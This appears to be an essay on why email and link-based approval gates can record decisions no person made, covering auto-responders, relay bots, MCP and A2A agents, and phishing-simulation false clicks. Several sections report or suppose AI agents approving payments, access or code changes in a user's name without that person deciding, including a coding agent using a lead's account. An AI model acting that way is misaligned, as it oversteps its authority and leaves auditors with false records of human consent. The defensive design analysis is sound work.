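The program that reads the replies, called a parser, must first match each reply to a request. ServiceNow's *Approval email notification templates*, a help page for service-desk software, tells approvers that their email address must match the one on the request. Oracle's workflow software puts a notification ID and an access key in each request and accepts a reply only if it contains the correct pair. Approvers can supply both by including the whole original message in their reply. An add-on described in Salesforce's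 *Configure Email Alerts for Approvers and Approval Requests* hides the request's ID in the email as white text on a white background.

A correct ID, key and sender address do not show that a person replied. The gate's email contains both the ID and the key, so any program that copies that email into its reply will include them. An auto-responder also normally sends from its owner's address.

The parser then has to find the decision. ServiceNow asks for "approve" in the subject line. Salesforce's *Email Approval Response FAQ* (2015) lists six words that can go in the first line of the reply: approve, approved, yes, reject, rejected and no. The Salesforce add-on instead searches the approver's whole comment for keywords, and Salesforce suggests "Approved", "Approve" and "Yes" for approval. The comment "I can't approve this" contains one of these approval keywords and none of the suggested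 rejection keywords.

### An out-of-office notice that approves a payment

Suppose the finance manager is on leave when the purchasing system sends an email with the subject "Payment 4471". The body contains a token and the instruction "Reply APPROVED to release $40,000 or REJECTED to stop it." The manager's auto-responder answers within seconds. Its reply reads "I'm away until Monday", followed by the first few lines of the original message. A careless parser handles it like this:

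1. The reply came from the finance manager's address, so the parser accepts the sender.
2. The auto-responder repeated the subject, so the parser finds payment 4471.
3. The quoted lines include the token, which is valid.
4. The parser searches the whole message for "approved" and finds it in the quoted instruction.
5. The parser writes "approved" beside the finance manager's name, and the gate releases the $40,000.

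The quoted instruction also contains "rejected", but this parser looks for "approved" first and stops once it finds it.

The auto-responder in this example isn't badly made. The internet standard for such programs, *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (RFC 3834; Moore, 2004), recommends that an automatic reply repeat the original subject after a short label. The standard's sample out-of-office program also quotes a few lines of the message, although the standard advises against including much of it.

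Moore also recommends that an out-of-office program send the same notice to the same sender only once every seven days. The first approval request during the manager's leave might therefore be approved by mistake, while the next few wait as they should. A developer who tried to reproduce the fault that afternoon would probably get no automatic reply and conclude that the gate worked.

An out-of-office notice can also trigger an approval or rejection without quoting anything. For example, "I will have no access to email" contains "no", one of the rejection keywords Salesforce suggests.

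### Reported cases

Few public reports describe an automatic reply being counted as an approval decision. The clearest one from a service desk is *Change approval by email*, an undated post on the user forum of ManageEngine, a software company. The system treated an approver's out-of-office email as a rejection and rejected the proposed change. The user was asking which words the system looked for, so what in the email triggered the rejection is unknown.

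Quoted text probably caused a more serious fault in another product, Novell Service Desk. According to Micro Focus' *Replying to an approval email with the text 'Reject' or 'No'* (2015), the system accepted requests that people had rejected in this way. The notice gives no cause, but its workaround was to delete the original message before sending the reply.

In the ServiceNow forum thread *Inbound Email Action for Approving / rejecting the request through email* (2019), a user described the same symptom and posted the script responsible. The script tries to remove the quoted message by cutting off the email at a fixed phrase. If the phrase is missing, it searches almost the entire email. It checks for "approved" first and looks for "rejected" only if that search fails. A reply of "rejected" above a quoted "approved" would then count as an approval, although nobody in the thread confirmed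 that this was the cause.

Another script on ServiceNow's site checks the subject for "approve" and "reject" and refuses the request if both appear, which is safer than approving it. But a person can also send conflicting replies in separate emails. A ServiceNow (2016) forum user found that a later email with "approve" in the subject turned a rejected request into an approved one. Salesforce avoids this by processing each request only once.

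Mailing lists have had this problem for longer, because many confirm a new subscription by emailing the address and waiting for a reply. In *Autoreplies confirm subscription invitations*, Ballard (2003) told the developers of Mailman, a mailing-list program, that an auto-responder could accept an invitation without the subscriber's knowledge. The developers addressed this about nine years later, in GNU Mailman 2.1.15. The bug's current page, which lists Ballard under the username Stoneyb, still shows it as awaiting work in version 3.0.

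Automatic replies more often cause smaller problems for service desks. SAP treats every incoming email as a customer response, so an out-of-office notice changes a ticket's status, and SAP leaves its own customers to filter out such notices. On another company's forum, rajsrk (2025) described the opposite problem, in which a rule for discarding out-of-office messages closed an active ticket because the requester's supervisor, who had been copied, was on leave.

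### Keeping automatic replies out

Much of the defence relies on Auto-Submitted, a header that RFC 3834 defines. A header is a line of technical information that mail programs usually hide from the reader. Auto-Submitted can have the value "no" for a message from a person, "auto-generated" for one that a program sends unprompted, or "auto-replied" for an automatic answer. A careful gate would work as follows:

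1. The gate labels each approval request "auto-generated". Auto-responders that follow the standard don't answer messages with this label. Mailman's developers added the header to their confirmation requests for this reason.
2. The gate uses one address for delivery failures and another for approvals. The standard tells out-of-office programs to write to the first, known as the Return-Path, while a person's reply normally goes to the Reply-To address.
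3. When a reply arrives, the parser discards it if its Auto-Submitted header has any value except "no".
4. The parser ignores quoted text and reads only the first line, which must contain a decision and nothing else besides a code.
5. The approver has to type a fresh code, issued for this request, beside the decision.
6. If anything is missing or unclear, the gate records no answer and keeps waiting.

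Labels and separate addresses work only when auto-responders follow the standard, and many don't. In cPanel's *Script autoresponder lacks of header field Auto-Submitted*, a user reported that the web-hosting software's auto-responder doesn't add that header. Atlassian's *Jira Service Management not rejecting or filtering automatic reply emails* describes out-of-office replies from Microsoft Exchange that got past a working filter. Hastie (2005), in *VERP for subscription confirmations?*, told other mailing-list managers that many automatic replies went to the Reply-To address. Some also repeated the subject of the message, which defeated the list software's guard against false confirmations. Hastie had added filters for phrases such as "out of office" and "vacation", but automatic replies still got through.

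Filtering on the header can also block wanted mail. Polkinghorne (2023), in *Question on mailing lists & crontab emails*, found that a university's mailing-list software was rejecting scheduled messages because they were correctly labeled "auto-generated". This side effect is acceptable for an approval gate, since a scheduled message shouldn't be approving payments anyway.

The code helps only if the approver has to type it. If the code is in the email, an auto-responder can copy it with the rest of the message, as it can with Oracle's access key. The gate can avoid accepting such copies from ordinary auto-responders by reading only the first line of the reply, since they put copied text lower down. An AI agent with access to the mailbox could still find the code and type it. The gate could instead display the code on a page that requires a login, but then the approver might as well make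 the decision there.

Treating an unclear reply as no answer would have prevented the mistaken rejection in the ManageEngine case. But if the gate answers every unclear reply with another email, and the approver's auto-responder answers each of those, the two programs can keep exchanging emails indefinitely. Sending a single reminder the next day, or a message to the manager's deputy, avoids this.

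### Scripts that answer on purpose

Some people deliberately set up programs to answer approval emails. AWS has published instructions for doing this with requests to approve certificates, which let browsers check that they have reached a genuine website. Before issuing a certificate, AWS has to verify that the customer controls the site's domain name. One way it does this is by emailing five standard addresses at the domain. The email names the domain, the AWS account and the certificate, asks the recipient to check that the request came from their own organisation, and links to a page with an approval button.

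AWS's *Migrating from email to DNS validation* says customers must "manually approve" an email for every renewal. But another AWS page, *Automate AWS Certificate Manager email validation*, suggests that organisations with many certificates may prefer a program that supplies "the required responses". The page reproduces the wording of the emails and lists changes that could break older programs. An approval button therefore doesn't guarantee that a person is involved.

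The email is meant to establish whether the organisation that controls the domain wants the certificate, so automating the reply is legitimate if the program checks this. It can compare the account and certificate with a list of the company's requests, perhaps more reliably than an employee with hundreds of these emails to read. A program that approves every message without checking would also approve a stranger's request, so its answer would be worthless as consent.

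Suppose company policy requires the finance manager to consider a $40,000 payment before it goes out, perhaps because an invoice can match a delivery and still look wrong to someone who knows the supplier. If the manager sets up a mail rule that answers "approved" to every request, nobody considers the payment. The rule defeats the purpose of the approval step even though the manager chose it freely, because the company didn't give the manager permission to skip the review.

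The company could legitimately decide that payments below $500 to known suppliers don't need a person's approval. That rule belongs in the approval gate, where the record can show that the rule approved the payment. If the rule is hidden in a mailbox instead, the same payments go through, but the record falsely shows that a person approved them.

The certificate industry is now abandoning email approval. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), which sets rules for certificate issuers, published a ballot to phase out the remaining methods that rely on email and phone calls. Google (2025) describes these methods as weaker signals and expects the change to take full effect by March 2028. According to Cybersecurity News' *AWS Certificate Manager to Discontinue Email Validation for Public Certificates* (2026), AWS will refuse new email-validated public certificates from 31 March 2027. It will stop supporting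 them entirely by 30 September 2027.

AWS is moving these customers to a method in which the owner adds an entry to the domain's public records once, and AWS checks it automatically at each renewal. This works because a computer can check who controls a domain. A company can't replace the finance manager's judgement with a similar check.

### Replies that an AI assistant writes

Unlike an out-of-office program, which sends the same notice whatever an email asks, an AI mail assistant can read the request and write a suitable answer. If an email asks the finance manager for approval, the assistant might send a reply from the manager's own account that begins with "Approved". Ignoring quoted text doesn't guard against such a reply, because the word "Approved" is in new text.

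The developer's design determines whether a person must approve the assistant's reply before it goes out. *Build a Human-in-the-Loop Email Agent*, a guide by de Mello from the email software company Nylas (last tested in May 2026), describes a design that requires approval. A language model sorts unread messages into urgent, routine and spam, then drafts replies to the urgent and routine ones. The drafts wait in a folder until a reviewer approves, edits or rejects them. A separate program sends every draft it finds in the folder for approved replies, so the safeguard also depends on who or what can put files there.

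Even if the manager approves every draft, they may not have considered the payment. De Mello's review screen shows the sender, the subject, the full draft, and at most the first 120 characters of the incoming message, which could easily leave out the supplier's bank account. The manager might see a polite two-line email beginning "Approved", find nothing wrong with the wording, and send it. The approval gate would then record a decision to pay $40,000.

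RFC 3834, a standard from 2004, covers assistants that send replies on their own. Its definition of a "personal responder" includes a program that analyses and classifies the mail sent to one address and answers accordingly. The standard says such a program should label its replies "auto-replied" and shouldn't answer a request labelled "auto-generated". It is less useful for replies that a program wrote and a person sent, because it forbids the "auto-replied" label on messages that a person generated manually and has no label for a mixture.

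A developer can avoid the ambiguity by keeping approval requests away from the assistant. To fix poor classification, De Mello suggests sorting some senders by fixed rules before the language model sees their messages. A similar rule could leave any message from the approval gate's address in the inbox, without a draft reply, for the manager to answer.

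## Relay bots and AI agents that answer in the approver's name

Link scanners, unfurlers and out-of-office programs approve requests by accident, without interpreting them. A relay bot or an AI agent can give an answer that fits the question, often through an account authorized to submit one. The gate then receives a well-formed approval from an expected source, with nothing to trigger filters for bots and automatic replies.

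### Relay bots

A company may put a relay bot between its approval gate and its chat program instead of connecting the two directly. The $40,000 request then travels like this:

1. The gate sends the request to the bot.
2. The bot posts it in a chat with the finance manager, with Approve and Reject buttons.
3. The manager presses Approve, and the chat program tells the bot which user pressed it.
4. The bot logs in to the gate with its own account and submits the decision.
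5. The gate checks the bot's key, writes the approval record and releases the payment.

The gate checks only the bot's account, so nothing visibly changes if the human drops out before the fourth step. If the record names the account that submitted the decision, it reads "approved by approvals-bot", which is true but identifies no person. If the bot also sends a name and the gate copies it, the record names the finance manager with no evidence except the bot's message. That record looks better but is easier to get wrong. A bot with a mistake in its user list would name the wrong manager, and a bot programmed to answer "approved" after an hour without a response would name a manager who never pressed anything.

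Call centres have long worked in a similar way. A message in *Review of draft-rosenberg-oauth-aauth-00*, a discussion on the mailing list for the access standard OAuth, describes a customer phoning to book a hotel room. The employee asks for some identifying details and makes the booking from a staff account that can reserve rooms for anyone. Older phone bots did the same from a service account, which belongs to a program. The reservation system relies on the employee or bot to identify the customer and understand the request correctly. The hotel can later ask an employee what the customer wanted, but it has only the logs if a bot made the booking.

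A clearer record would identify the approver and the bot separately. *Agent-Human Interaction* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, has each complete event identify both a "Participant" and an "Actor". For the payment, one field could name the finance manager and the other the bot. An auditor would then know that the decision had come through a bot, and could look for the button press in the chat program's log.

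Some people want a program's message to count as their approval. In *Webhook-triggered Grok Bot routine should count as user intent*, a user of the AI assistant Grok Bot describes routines that start with a webhook, an automatic message from another program. The assistant does the work but stops for approval before sending the result, because the user hasn't mentioned sending it in recent chat. The user asks that a signed webhook count as approval for follow-up actions listed in advance. Any other action would still need a person's approval.

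This is a reasonable request for standing permission, but the signature identifies only the program that sent the webhook, and the user may be asleep when the webhook arrives. As with the rule for small payments, the record should show that a standing permission covered the action.

### Code review bots

Like Bashi AI, many software teams require someone other than a change's author to approve it. On GitHub, the reviewer can be a bot with its own account, and some teams use one to approve routine updates. The record is accurate, since it names the bot. The danger is that a change can meet a one-approval requirement without a second person reviewing it, even if the team wrote the rule to ensure that a person would.

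GitHub has several rules that limit when software can approve changes. An account can't approve its own change. Project owners decide whether GitHub's automated workflows may approve changes, and that permission is off by default in new projects. In 2025, GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, could only leave comments, so its reviews didn't count towards the required approvals.

All these rules depend on which account submits the review. The limits on bots never applied at Bashi AI, because the coding agent used the technical lead's account. The company could have given the agent its own account that lacked permission to approve, but that works only if the agent can't also use the lead's login. A coding agent that runs on a developer's computer may have access to whatever accounts are signed in there.

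### When software answers an MCP request

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools. The program that offers a tool is the server, and the program in which a person runs the agent is the client. When a server needs something from the person during a task, such as approval for a payment, it sends the client an "elicitation" request. The client answers "accept", "decline" or "cancel".

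The protocol defines "accept" to mean that the user explicitly approved, such as by clicking Submit. But it lets each client decide how to ask, and the server can't check whether the client asked at all. In Claude Code, for example, a user can set up a script to answer these requests. According to Anthropic's documentation, no dialog then appears and the server receives an ordinary "accept". In the documentation's example, an issue tracker repeatedly asks which project to use, and the script fills in the same project each time. That use is sensible, but the server would receive the same "accept" if a script approved a $40,000 payment.

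Application developers can cause the same problem by mistake. *mcp elicitation*, a guide from the AI application toolkit AI SDK, leaves the application to collect the answer. Its sample code returns an invented user's details instead of asking anyone. The code includes comments instructing developers to add their own logic, but a developer who forgot would have a client that answers on its own.

Since November 2025, MCP has also had a safer option, in which a server asks the client to send the user to a web page outside the client. The client must show the full address and get the user's consent before opening the page. It must not fetch the page in advance, as an unfurler would, and it must open the page in a way that prevents both the client and the language model from reading it.

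With this option, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page. The server checks separately whether the user finished there. If a Claude Code script answers "accept", the page never opens, so a properly built server keeps waiting. The server must also verify who opened the page, usually through a login, and must not trust a name the client supplies.

The protocol requires this option when a server requests passwords, payment credentials or similar secrets. A plain "yes" to a payment isn't a secret, so a server can apparently still request it through an ordinary form, which a script can answer.

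Even a genuine approval can cover more than the person intended. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, 2026), a large study of MCP servers, found that most of them kept a user's first authorization in force for later requests, whichever program made them. If the finance manager authorized the payment tool for one agent, another program might be able to use it later under the same permission.

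### When one agent answers another

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent hand a task to another. More than 150 organisations support it, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). The protocol treats the receiving agent as opaque. The agent that hands over the task can see the state of the task and a description of the receiving agent, but not that agent's tools, memory or plans.

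One of those states is "input required". Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers, defines it as a need for "additional user input". The word "user" can mislead, because A2A gives that label to any message from the client, and the client may itself be an agent.

Suppose the finance manager tells an assistant to pay the month's invoices. The assistant gives the job to the purchasing agent, which asks a payment agent at another company to pay the supplier. The payment agent stops, sets the task to "input required" and asks whether the finance manager approves the $40,000 payment.

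The question goes to the purchasing agent, the program that requested the payment. That agent could pass the question back to the assistant, which could ask the manager. It might instead conclude that the invoice matches the delivery and that the manager wants the invoices settled, and reply "Yes, approved." The payment agent receives the reply as a "user" message on the correct task.

By checking the client's credentials, the payment agent can establish which client answered and when, but not whether anyone asked the manager or what the manager saw.

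The client's code may not make it obvious whether a person or a program answered, either. *Advanced*, part of the documentation for the agent-building toolkit AG2, explains that when a remote agent asks for input, the client runs a function the developer supplied and sends back the result. In AG2's example, the function waits for someone to type an answer. A function that asked a language model instead could return its text in the same way.

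A2A has another state, "auth required", for tasks that need authorization. *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives human approval before a destructive action as an example. But the client may resolve the request by contacting "another human, agent, or service". If the client is an agent working for another client, it may pass the request further back, which can produce a long chain. Google Cloud's page describes this state only as a need for authentication, so a developer who relied on that page might use "input required" for approvals instead.

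The specification recommends that the agent receive, through a separate secure channel, the credential that proves authorization. This keeps the credential away from the agents in between, but it doesn't establish that a person made the decision, since a service may have supplied the credential.

Information also gets lost when one agent delegates to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that summarizes a user's task and gives part of it to a second agent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the user. The tool can verify the credential, but it can't connect the action to what the user authorized. For this reason, *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the receiving agent must check both the current request and the earlier authority behind it.

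According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production system can establish who authorized the final action once agents delegate to other agents. *HDP* (2026) is an early proposal to fix this with a signed token that carries a person's authorization along the whole chain of delegation. It cites a survey in which only one of thirty deployed agent systems signed its requests cryptographically.

A signed token would help an auditor trace the $40,000 payment back to the finance manager. But if the manager had authorized only "settle the month's invoices", the token would prove nothing more specific than that. The payment agent would still need a separate answer about this supplier and amount.

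### Agents with access to a mailbox or browser

A gate can avoid the chain by contacting the finance manager directly, for example by emailing a one-time code that the manager must enter to approve the payment. But entering the code shows only that someone or something could read the mailbox. That was better evidence that a person had responded when only the manager had access.

Personal AI agents now often have this access too. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) report in *I-HITL* that people are rapidly adopting personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, and frequently give them access to email, payment methods and signed-in browsers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes assistants that can complete tasks on a person's computer on their own initiative.

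On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended Dots, previously available mainly on its expensive Pro plan, to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that Dots is available on two business plans and enabled by default for Enterprise customers. It works across a user's apps, and Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that it can sign in to websites through a password manager. Availability doesn't show how many people have connected their mailboxes, but designers of approval gates can no longer assume that only the approver reads the approver's email.

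Suppose that before a flight, the finance manager connects such an agent to a work mailbox and asks it to deal with anything routine. The approval request arrives, followed by the code. The agent finds that the invoice matches a delivery, decides that the payment is routine and enters the code before the manager has read the request. Nobody has attacked the system, and the agent may have interpreted its instructions as covering the approval.

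A signed-in browser creates the same problem without a code. A confirmation page stops a scanner that only opens links, but a browser agent can read the page and press the button. Requiring a login doesn't help if the finance manager is already logged in. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) explains that the website receives the agent's request as part of the user's valid session. The approval record would then name the manager, and might even show the network address of the manager's own computer.

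OpenAI requires approval for some of what its agents do. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that US subscribers can approve purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. This covers purchases the agent makes for its user, but it wouldn't necessarily cover a reply to a company's purchasing system, because the agent would be answering an email and the company's software would make the payment.

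OpenAI also plans to give these agents their own email addresses. A gate could easily refuse an answer from an agent's address, but that wouldn't help if the agent could also send messages from the manager's account.

### Why model behaviour is a weaker guarantee

Experiments show that agents can answer for their users. Hossen found that browser agents approved account access that their users had never asked them to grant. Breckenridge and colleagues found that agents with mailbox access could pass approval steps protected by emailed codes.

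Results in the second study varied widely by model. Of the ten models tested, only the Claude models resisted every attempt. This is good evidence that some models are much harder to misuse than others, but the researchers didn't tailor the attempts to each model, so more targeted ones might have succeeded. They recommend using the latest models but call this kind of resistance "not a solid foundation for security", since new attacks keep appearing.

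Hossen's results support that caution. One of the two models that granted unwanted access was Claude Haiku 4.5, an older member of the Claude family. Even when explicitly told that only the user's task could authorize access, it approved the request in 7 of 10 test runs. The studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

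The company that runs the approval gate also has little control over which model its approvers use. The finance manager might switch to a different assistant next month, or the assistant's maker might replace the model behind it. An outside approver could use an agent the company has never heard of.

Resistance to manipulation wouldn't prevent the mistake before the flight either, because the manager did ask the agent to handle routine matters and the agent misjudged what that included. A more obedient model might be just as likely to approve the payment.

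An approval channel that the agent can't reach protects the approval regardless of which model the manager uses or what the agent concludes. For example, the gate could require an answer from a device with no connection to the agent. A phone that copies its text messages to the manager's computer wouldn't qualify if the agent could read them there. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a trusted device or equivalent is necessary if the agent may control the computer. Without one, a service can still limit the damage by checking requests against the user's task, as Hossen proposes.

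Breckenridge and colleagues reported their findings to Circle, which provides digital wallets for AI agents and requires an emailed code to change a wallet's spending limits. Circle has since added a warning to its documentation not to give agents access to email. An agent without that access couldn't get the codes, but the warning only helps wallet owners who read and follow it, and handling email is one of the main things people want a personal agent to do.

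## Telling machine clicks from human clicks: evidence from phishing simulations

An approval gate could try to recognise visits from software and ignore them, as n8n's user-agent filter does. Companies that run phishing simulations have worked on the same problem for years. In these simulations, an employer sends its staff a harmless fake phishing email and logs who clicks the link. People who click usually see a page explaining what they missed. According to Fortra, a security software company, employers use the results to judge how well staff spot scams and whether they need training.

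### How employees fail without clicking

A phishing simulation identifies employees in much the same way as an approval link identifies an approver. In *What You See is Not What You Get*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2023) used GoPhish, a program that gives each recipient an ID and matches every link visit to one of these IDs. It logs the time, the network address and the user-agent string, but it can't determine who or what made the visit. If a scanner opens the link, GoPhish logs a false click, which is a visit by software counted as a person's click.

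A real person's name beside a click is therefore weak evidence that the person clicked. Marketers track their newsletters with the same kind of link. In the forum thread *Massively Inflated Clicks March 2026* (2026), one marketer saw that a surge of clicks matched real people in the company's database and so doubted that bots had caused it. A scanner's clicks would match real people too, since each link is assigned to a recipient.

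Employees who correctly report a simulated phishing email can still be recorded as having failed the test. Fortra describes this happening when they use their mail program's standard "Mark as Phishing" button. The mail provider then scans the link, and the simulation logs a click. Similarly, if the finance manager reported the approval email for the $40,000 request as phishing, the resulting scan could approve the payment.

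GoldPhish's *Why are clicks being recorded when users say they didn’t click anything?*, a help page from a company that runs phishing simulations, attributes most unusually high click rates, including rates of 100%, to security tools. It says false clicks can continue after an employer exempts the emails from scanning, especially if the employer has several layers of security software.

A false click can have consequences for the employee. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) describes an experiment at a large Swiss company in which some employees who failed a test received a warning the next morning, with a copy to their manager. A second failure led to compulsory training. The researchers counted a test as failed only if someone submitted login details on the fake website, so a scanner that only opened the link wouldn't have got anyone into trouble, as it could at an employer that counts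 clicks.

### The signals and their errors

People need time to notice and read an email, so a click within seconds of delivery probably came from software. KnowBe4 tells customers to suspect a bot if the delivery, opening and click all fall within a minute of each other. But a finance manager who is expecting a request might well answer it within a minute. Late clicks can also come from software, since KnowBe4 notes that VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious links, sometimes takes several hours.

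Waiting a few seconds before counting clicks is therefore unreliable. In the marketers' forum thread *Bot or Not?* (Ronen-Was-SRpro, 2018), one user suggested a ten-second wait. Another replied that a scanner might click later than that, and that the marketing software couldn't measure time so precisely. An approval gate also has no record of when the email reached the inbox.

**Many links opened at once.** A person answering an approval request normally opens one link. If both Approve and Reject are opened within a second, software probably opened them. This test misses scanners that open only one link, and it can mistake a curious person who opens both for software.

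If a single network address opens links sent to forty employees, the clicks may come from the company's mail gateway. But people in the same office often share one public address, so forty human clicks could look the same. A large scanning service can also spread its visits over many addresses, so no single one stands out.

KnowBe4 suggests checking the user-agent string for browsers or operating systems that nobody in the company uses, and for outdated versions. This check would also flag an employee reading email on an old tablet at home, and it would miss a scanner that sends a current browser's string. Zhuo and colleagues found that Apple's mail program sent the same uninformative string, "Mozilla/5.0", from Macs, iPads and iPhones.

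Public records show which organisation a network address belongs to, which can help identify machine clicks. Zhuo and colleagues discarded visits from hosting companies and email providers because employees normally connect through an ordinary internet provider. This rule would also discard some real clicks, such as those made in the isolated browsers described earlier, which run on a security company's servers. It can also miss software, since KnowBe4 warns that VirusTotal's visits may appear to come from an ordinary internet provider. An unfamiliar address is even weaker evidence of a machine click, because employees also click from mobile networks, home connections and public Wi-Fi.

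The sender can include a link that people can't see and treat anything that opens it as software. One user in Ronen-Was-SRpro's thread hid the link behind an image one pixel wide, and the sales team reported better leads after the company began excluding contacts whose hidden link was opened. But that user couldn't separate a scanner's visit from a later click by the same contact, so excluding the contact also discarded any real click. A scanner that opens only some links may also miss the hidden one.

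Ronen-Was-SRpro compared 327 logged clicks with visits to the page behind the link and concluded that only 91 came from people. Others pointed out that bots can load pages too, and one recommended counting only visitors who then clicked something on the page or submitted a form.

A related check is whether the log shows that the email was opened before the click. Simulations detect openings with a tiny image that loads when the email is opened, but many mail programs block such images. Zhuo and colleagues discarded clicks with no recorded opening because they needed to know which device the person had used, and they acknowledged that some of those clicks were probably real.

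### Combining the signals

SoSafe, a company that runs phishing simulations, combines several of these signals. Its filter, which went live on 4 March 2026, scores each click on timing, source and similar evidence. Clicks that score above a threshold are left out of the reports. If something opens the hidden link in an email, the filter attributes every click on that email from the same network address to software.

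Combining signals should help, because a scanner that passes one test may fail another. Even then, lowering the threshold for classifying a click as automated catches more scanners but also discards more clicks by people.

An approval gate allows less time to judge a click than a phishing simulation, where the employer can wait until the end and then examine all the visits together. SoSafe also keeps the clicks it filters out, so someone can check them later. In the invented $40,000 example, the scanner's visit to the Reject link would have shown that the visitor was software, but the gate had released the payment one second earlier.

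The gate could hold each approved payment for ten minutes and cancel the approval if suspicious visits followed. This would work against a scanner that opens every link in quick succession. It wouldn't help if the scanner opened only the Approve link, because no further visit would reveal the mistake.

### How field studies handled false clicks

Large studies of phishing training depend on click logs, but they differ in how they handle clicks made by software. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, has the most explicit correction. It covers 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health over eight months. The hospital system had configured Microsoft's email software not to visit the simulation's links, but in two early months one setting was wrong for some of the emails, and the software could visit their links.

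The researchers responded by removing every failure that came from a Microsoft network. If an employee had also clicked from another network, that click stayed in the data. This was a sensible correction for a known fault, but it would have missed a scanner on anyone else's network. In describing this step, the researchers don't say how many clicks they removed.

Zhuo and colleagues sent a fake email to 12,639 addresses at one organisation. After filtering by network owner, they removed 27 users with more than 20 interactions and 22 who had clicked from several mail programs. They removed these 49 users because they were comparing phones with computers and couldn't assign them to a single device, not because they had concluded that the activity came from bots. Removing them could still affect the results, since only 285 people who had clicked remained in the final data.

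In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) studied 12,511 employees of a financial technology company, each of whom received one fake email, and recorded a click rate of 10.4%. They list security gateways, antivirus software and browser extensions as possible sources of false clicks. They accept that they can't eliminate these clicks completely, but argue that the large sample and the balance between groups limit their effect.

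The balance between groups is the stronger part of that argument. A larger sample reduces random variation, but it doesn't reduce the share of emails that get false clicks from scanners. If 10% of people really click and scanners open the links in a random 5% of emails, the recorded rate is 14.5% rather than 15%, because some of the scanned emails go to people who click anyway.

Scanners distort a comparison between trained and untrained employees much less, because they inflate both groups' rates. In the same invented case, false clicks shrink the difference between the groups by only 5%. Ho and colleagues found that trained employees failed 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. If that were the true difference, these false clicks would reduce it to about 1.6 points.

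One of Rozema and Davis's measures is much more sensitive to false clicks. For each fake email, they checked whether the first report to the security team came before the first click, and it did for nine of the 17 emails they could compare. A single false click at delivery would have reversed the result for any of those nine, however many people were in the study. The nine results therefore also suggest that scanners weren't routinely opening the links in those emails on arrival.

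*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) never mentions machine clicks, although the company it studied had software that followed links in emails that employees reported. The researchers sent 117,864 simulated phishing emails to 14,733 people and logged 6,680 clicks. They also counted 4,885 "dangerous actions", such as submitting a password or enabling macros (small programs inside a document).

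A scanner that only opens links wouldn't perform either action. That leaves 1,795 emails, about 1.5% of those sent, for which the log contained only a click. Even if software had caused all of those clicks, the count of dangerous actions would not change.

In the later Swiss experiment, Lain's group didn't count a click alone as a failure, because people often open a website to inspect it before deciding whether to trust it. The finance manager who tapped Approve expecting to see the invoice was doing much the same thing.

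*Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 fake emails sent to university employees and found a click rate of 12.47%. The main text calls the dataset "cleaned" but doesn't mention software that clicks, so it is unclear whether the researchers removed machine clicks.

The study examines people who click repeatedly. Employees who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. The researchers attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between employees, but a scanner that regularly opened the links in certain mailboxes would produce the same pattern.

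One result suggests that scanners weren't the whole explanation. A scanner would probably have left the training page quickly, but the tendency to click again was slightly stronger among people who had spent at least 20 seconds on the page than among those who had left within ten seconds or let it time out.

### How common false clicks are

SoSafe estimates that software makes about 8% of the clicks in its customers' simulations, and well over 15% at some companies. This is a vendor's figure, and the true share may be higher. SoSafe tells customers that their reports now reflect only genuine employee clicks, but it warns on the same page that the filter works reliably only for Microsoft's Safe Links.

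Vendors report much higher shares for marketing emails. GlueLetter's *Bot clicks in 2026* attributes 56% of more than 105 million newsletter clicks to bots. Omeda reports that 87.3% of the clicks it recorded in the first quarter of 2026 came from non-human sources. Each company uses its own detection method, which may explain part of the gap.

The kind of email probably matters too. Employers usually try to exempt simulations from scanning, but newsletter publishers can't arrange this with every reader's company. Newsletters also tend to contain more links. Suppose a publisher sends 1,000 people a newsletter with 20 links. Scanners open every link in 50 of the emails, and 100 people click once each. Software then accounts for 1,000 of the 1,100 clicks, or 91%, although scanners opened links in only 5% of the emails.

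Anyone building an approval gate needs that second percentage, the share of emails in which software opens a link, but none of these vendor figures provides it. In a simulation with a 15% click rate, SoSafe's average of 8% of clicks being false would mean false clicks in about 1.2% of emails. The rate could be higher for approval emails, particularly when they go to outside companies that haven't exempted them from scanning. A company could measure its own rate by sending test requests that nobody should answer.

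### Fifteen decisions that nobody made

The following example uses invented numbers. A company sends 1,000 approval emails, and scanners open an approval link in 300 of them. The company's filter recognises the scanner in 95% of those cases, so it correctly ignores 285. The gate treats the other 15 as answers:

1,000 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.95) = 15

The log now contains 15 decisions that nobody made. This count assumes that the filter judges all of a scanner's visits to one email together. If the scanner opened both Approve and Reject, and the filter had a separate 5% chance of missing each visit, at least one visit would get through in about 29 of the 300 cases.

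In a phishing simulation, 15 errors like these would hardly change the overall result. If 100 out of 1,000 employees really clicked and 15 others were wrongly recorded as clicking, the recorded rate would be 11.5% instead of 10%, and the employer would probably plan the same training. But those 15 people would unfairly have a failure on their record.

Payments don't average out like this. If each of the 15 false decisions approved a $40,000 payment, the company would pay out $600,000 without anyone's agreement. The correct decisions on the other 985 requests wouldn't recover that money, and they would make the false ones harder to find, because an auditor would see 1,000 similar entries with no sign of which 15 were wrong.

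A better filter reduces the number of false decisions, but it would have to recognise more than 99.6% of the scanned cases to bring the expected number below one per 1,000 emails. If the company sent 1,000 requests every month, even a filter that recognised 99.7% would let through about 11 false decisions a year.

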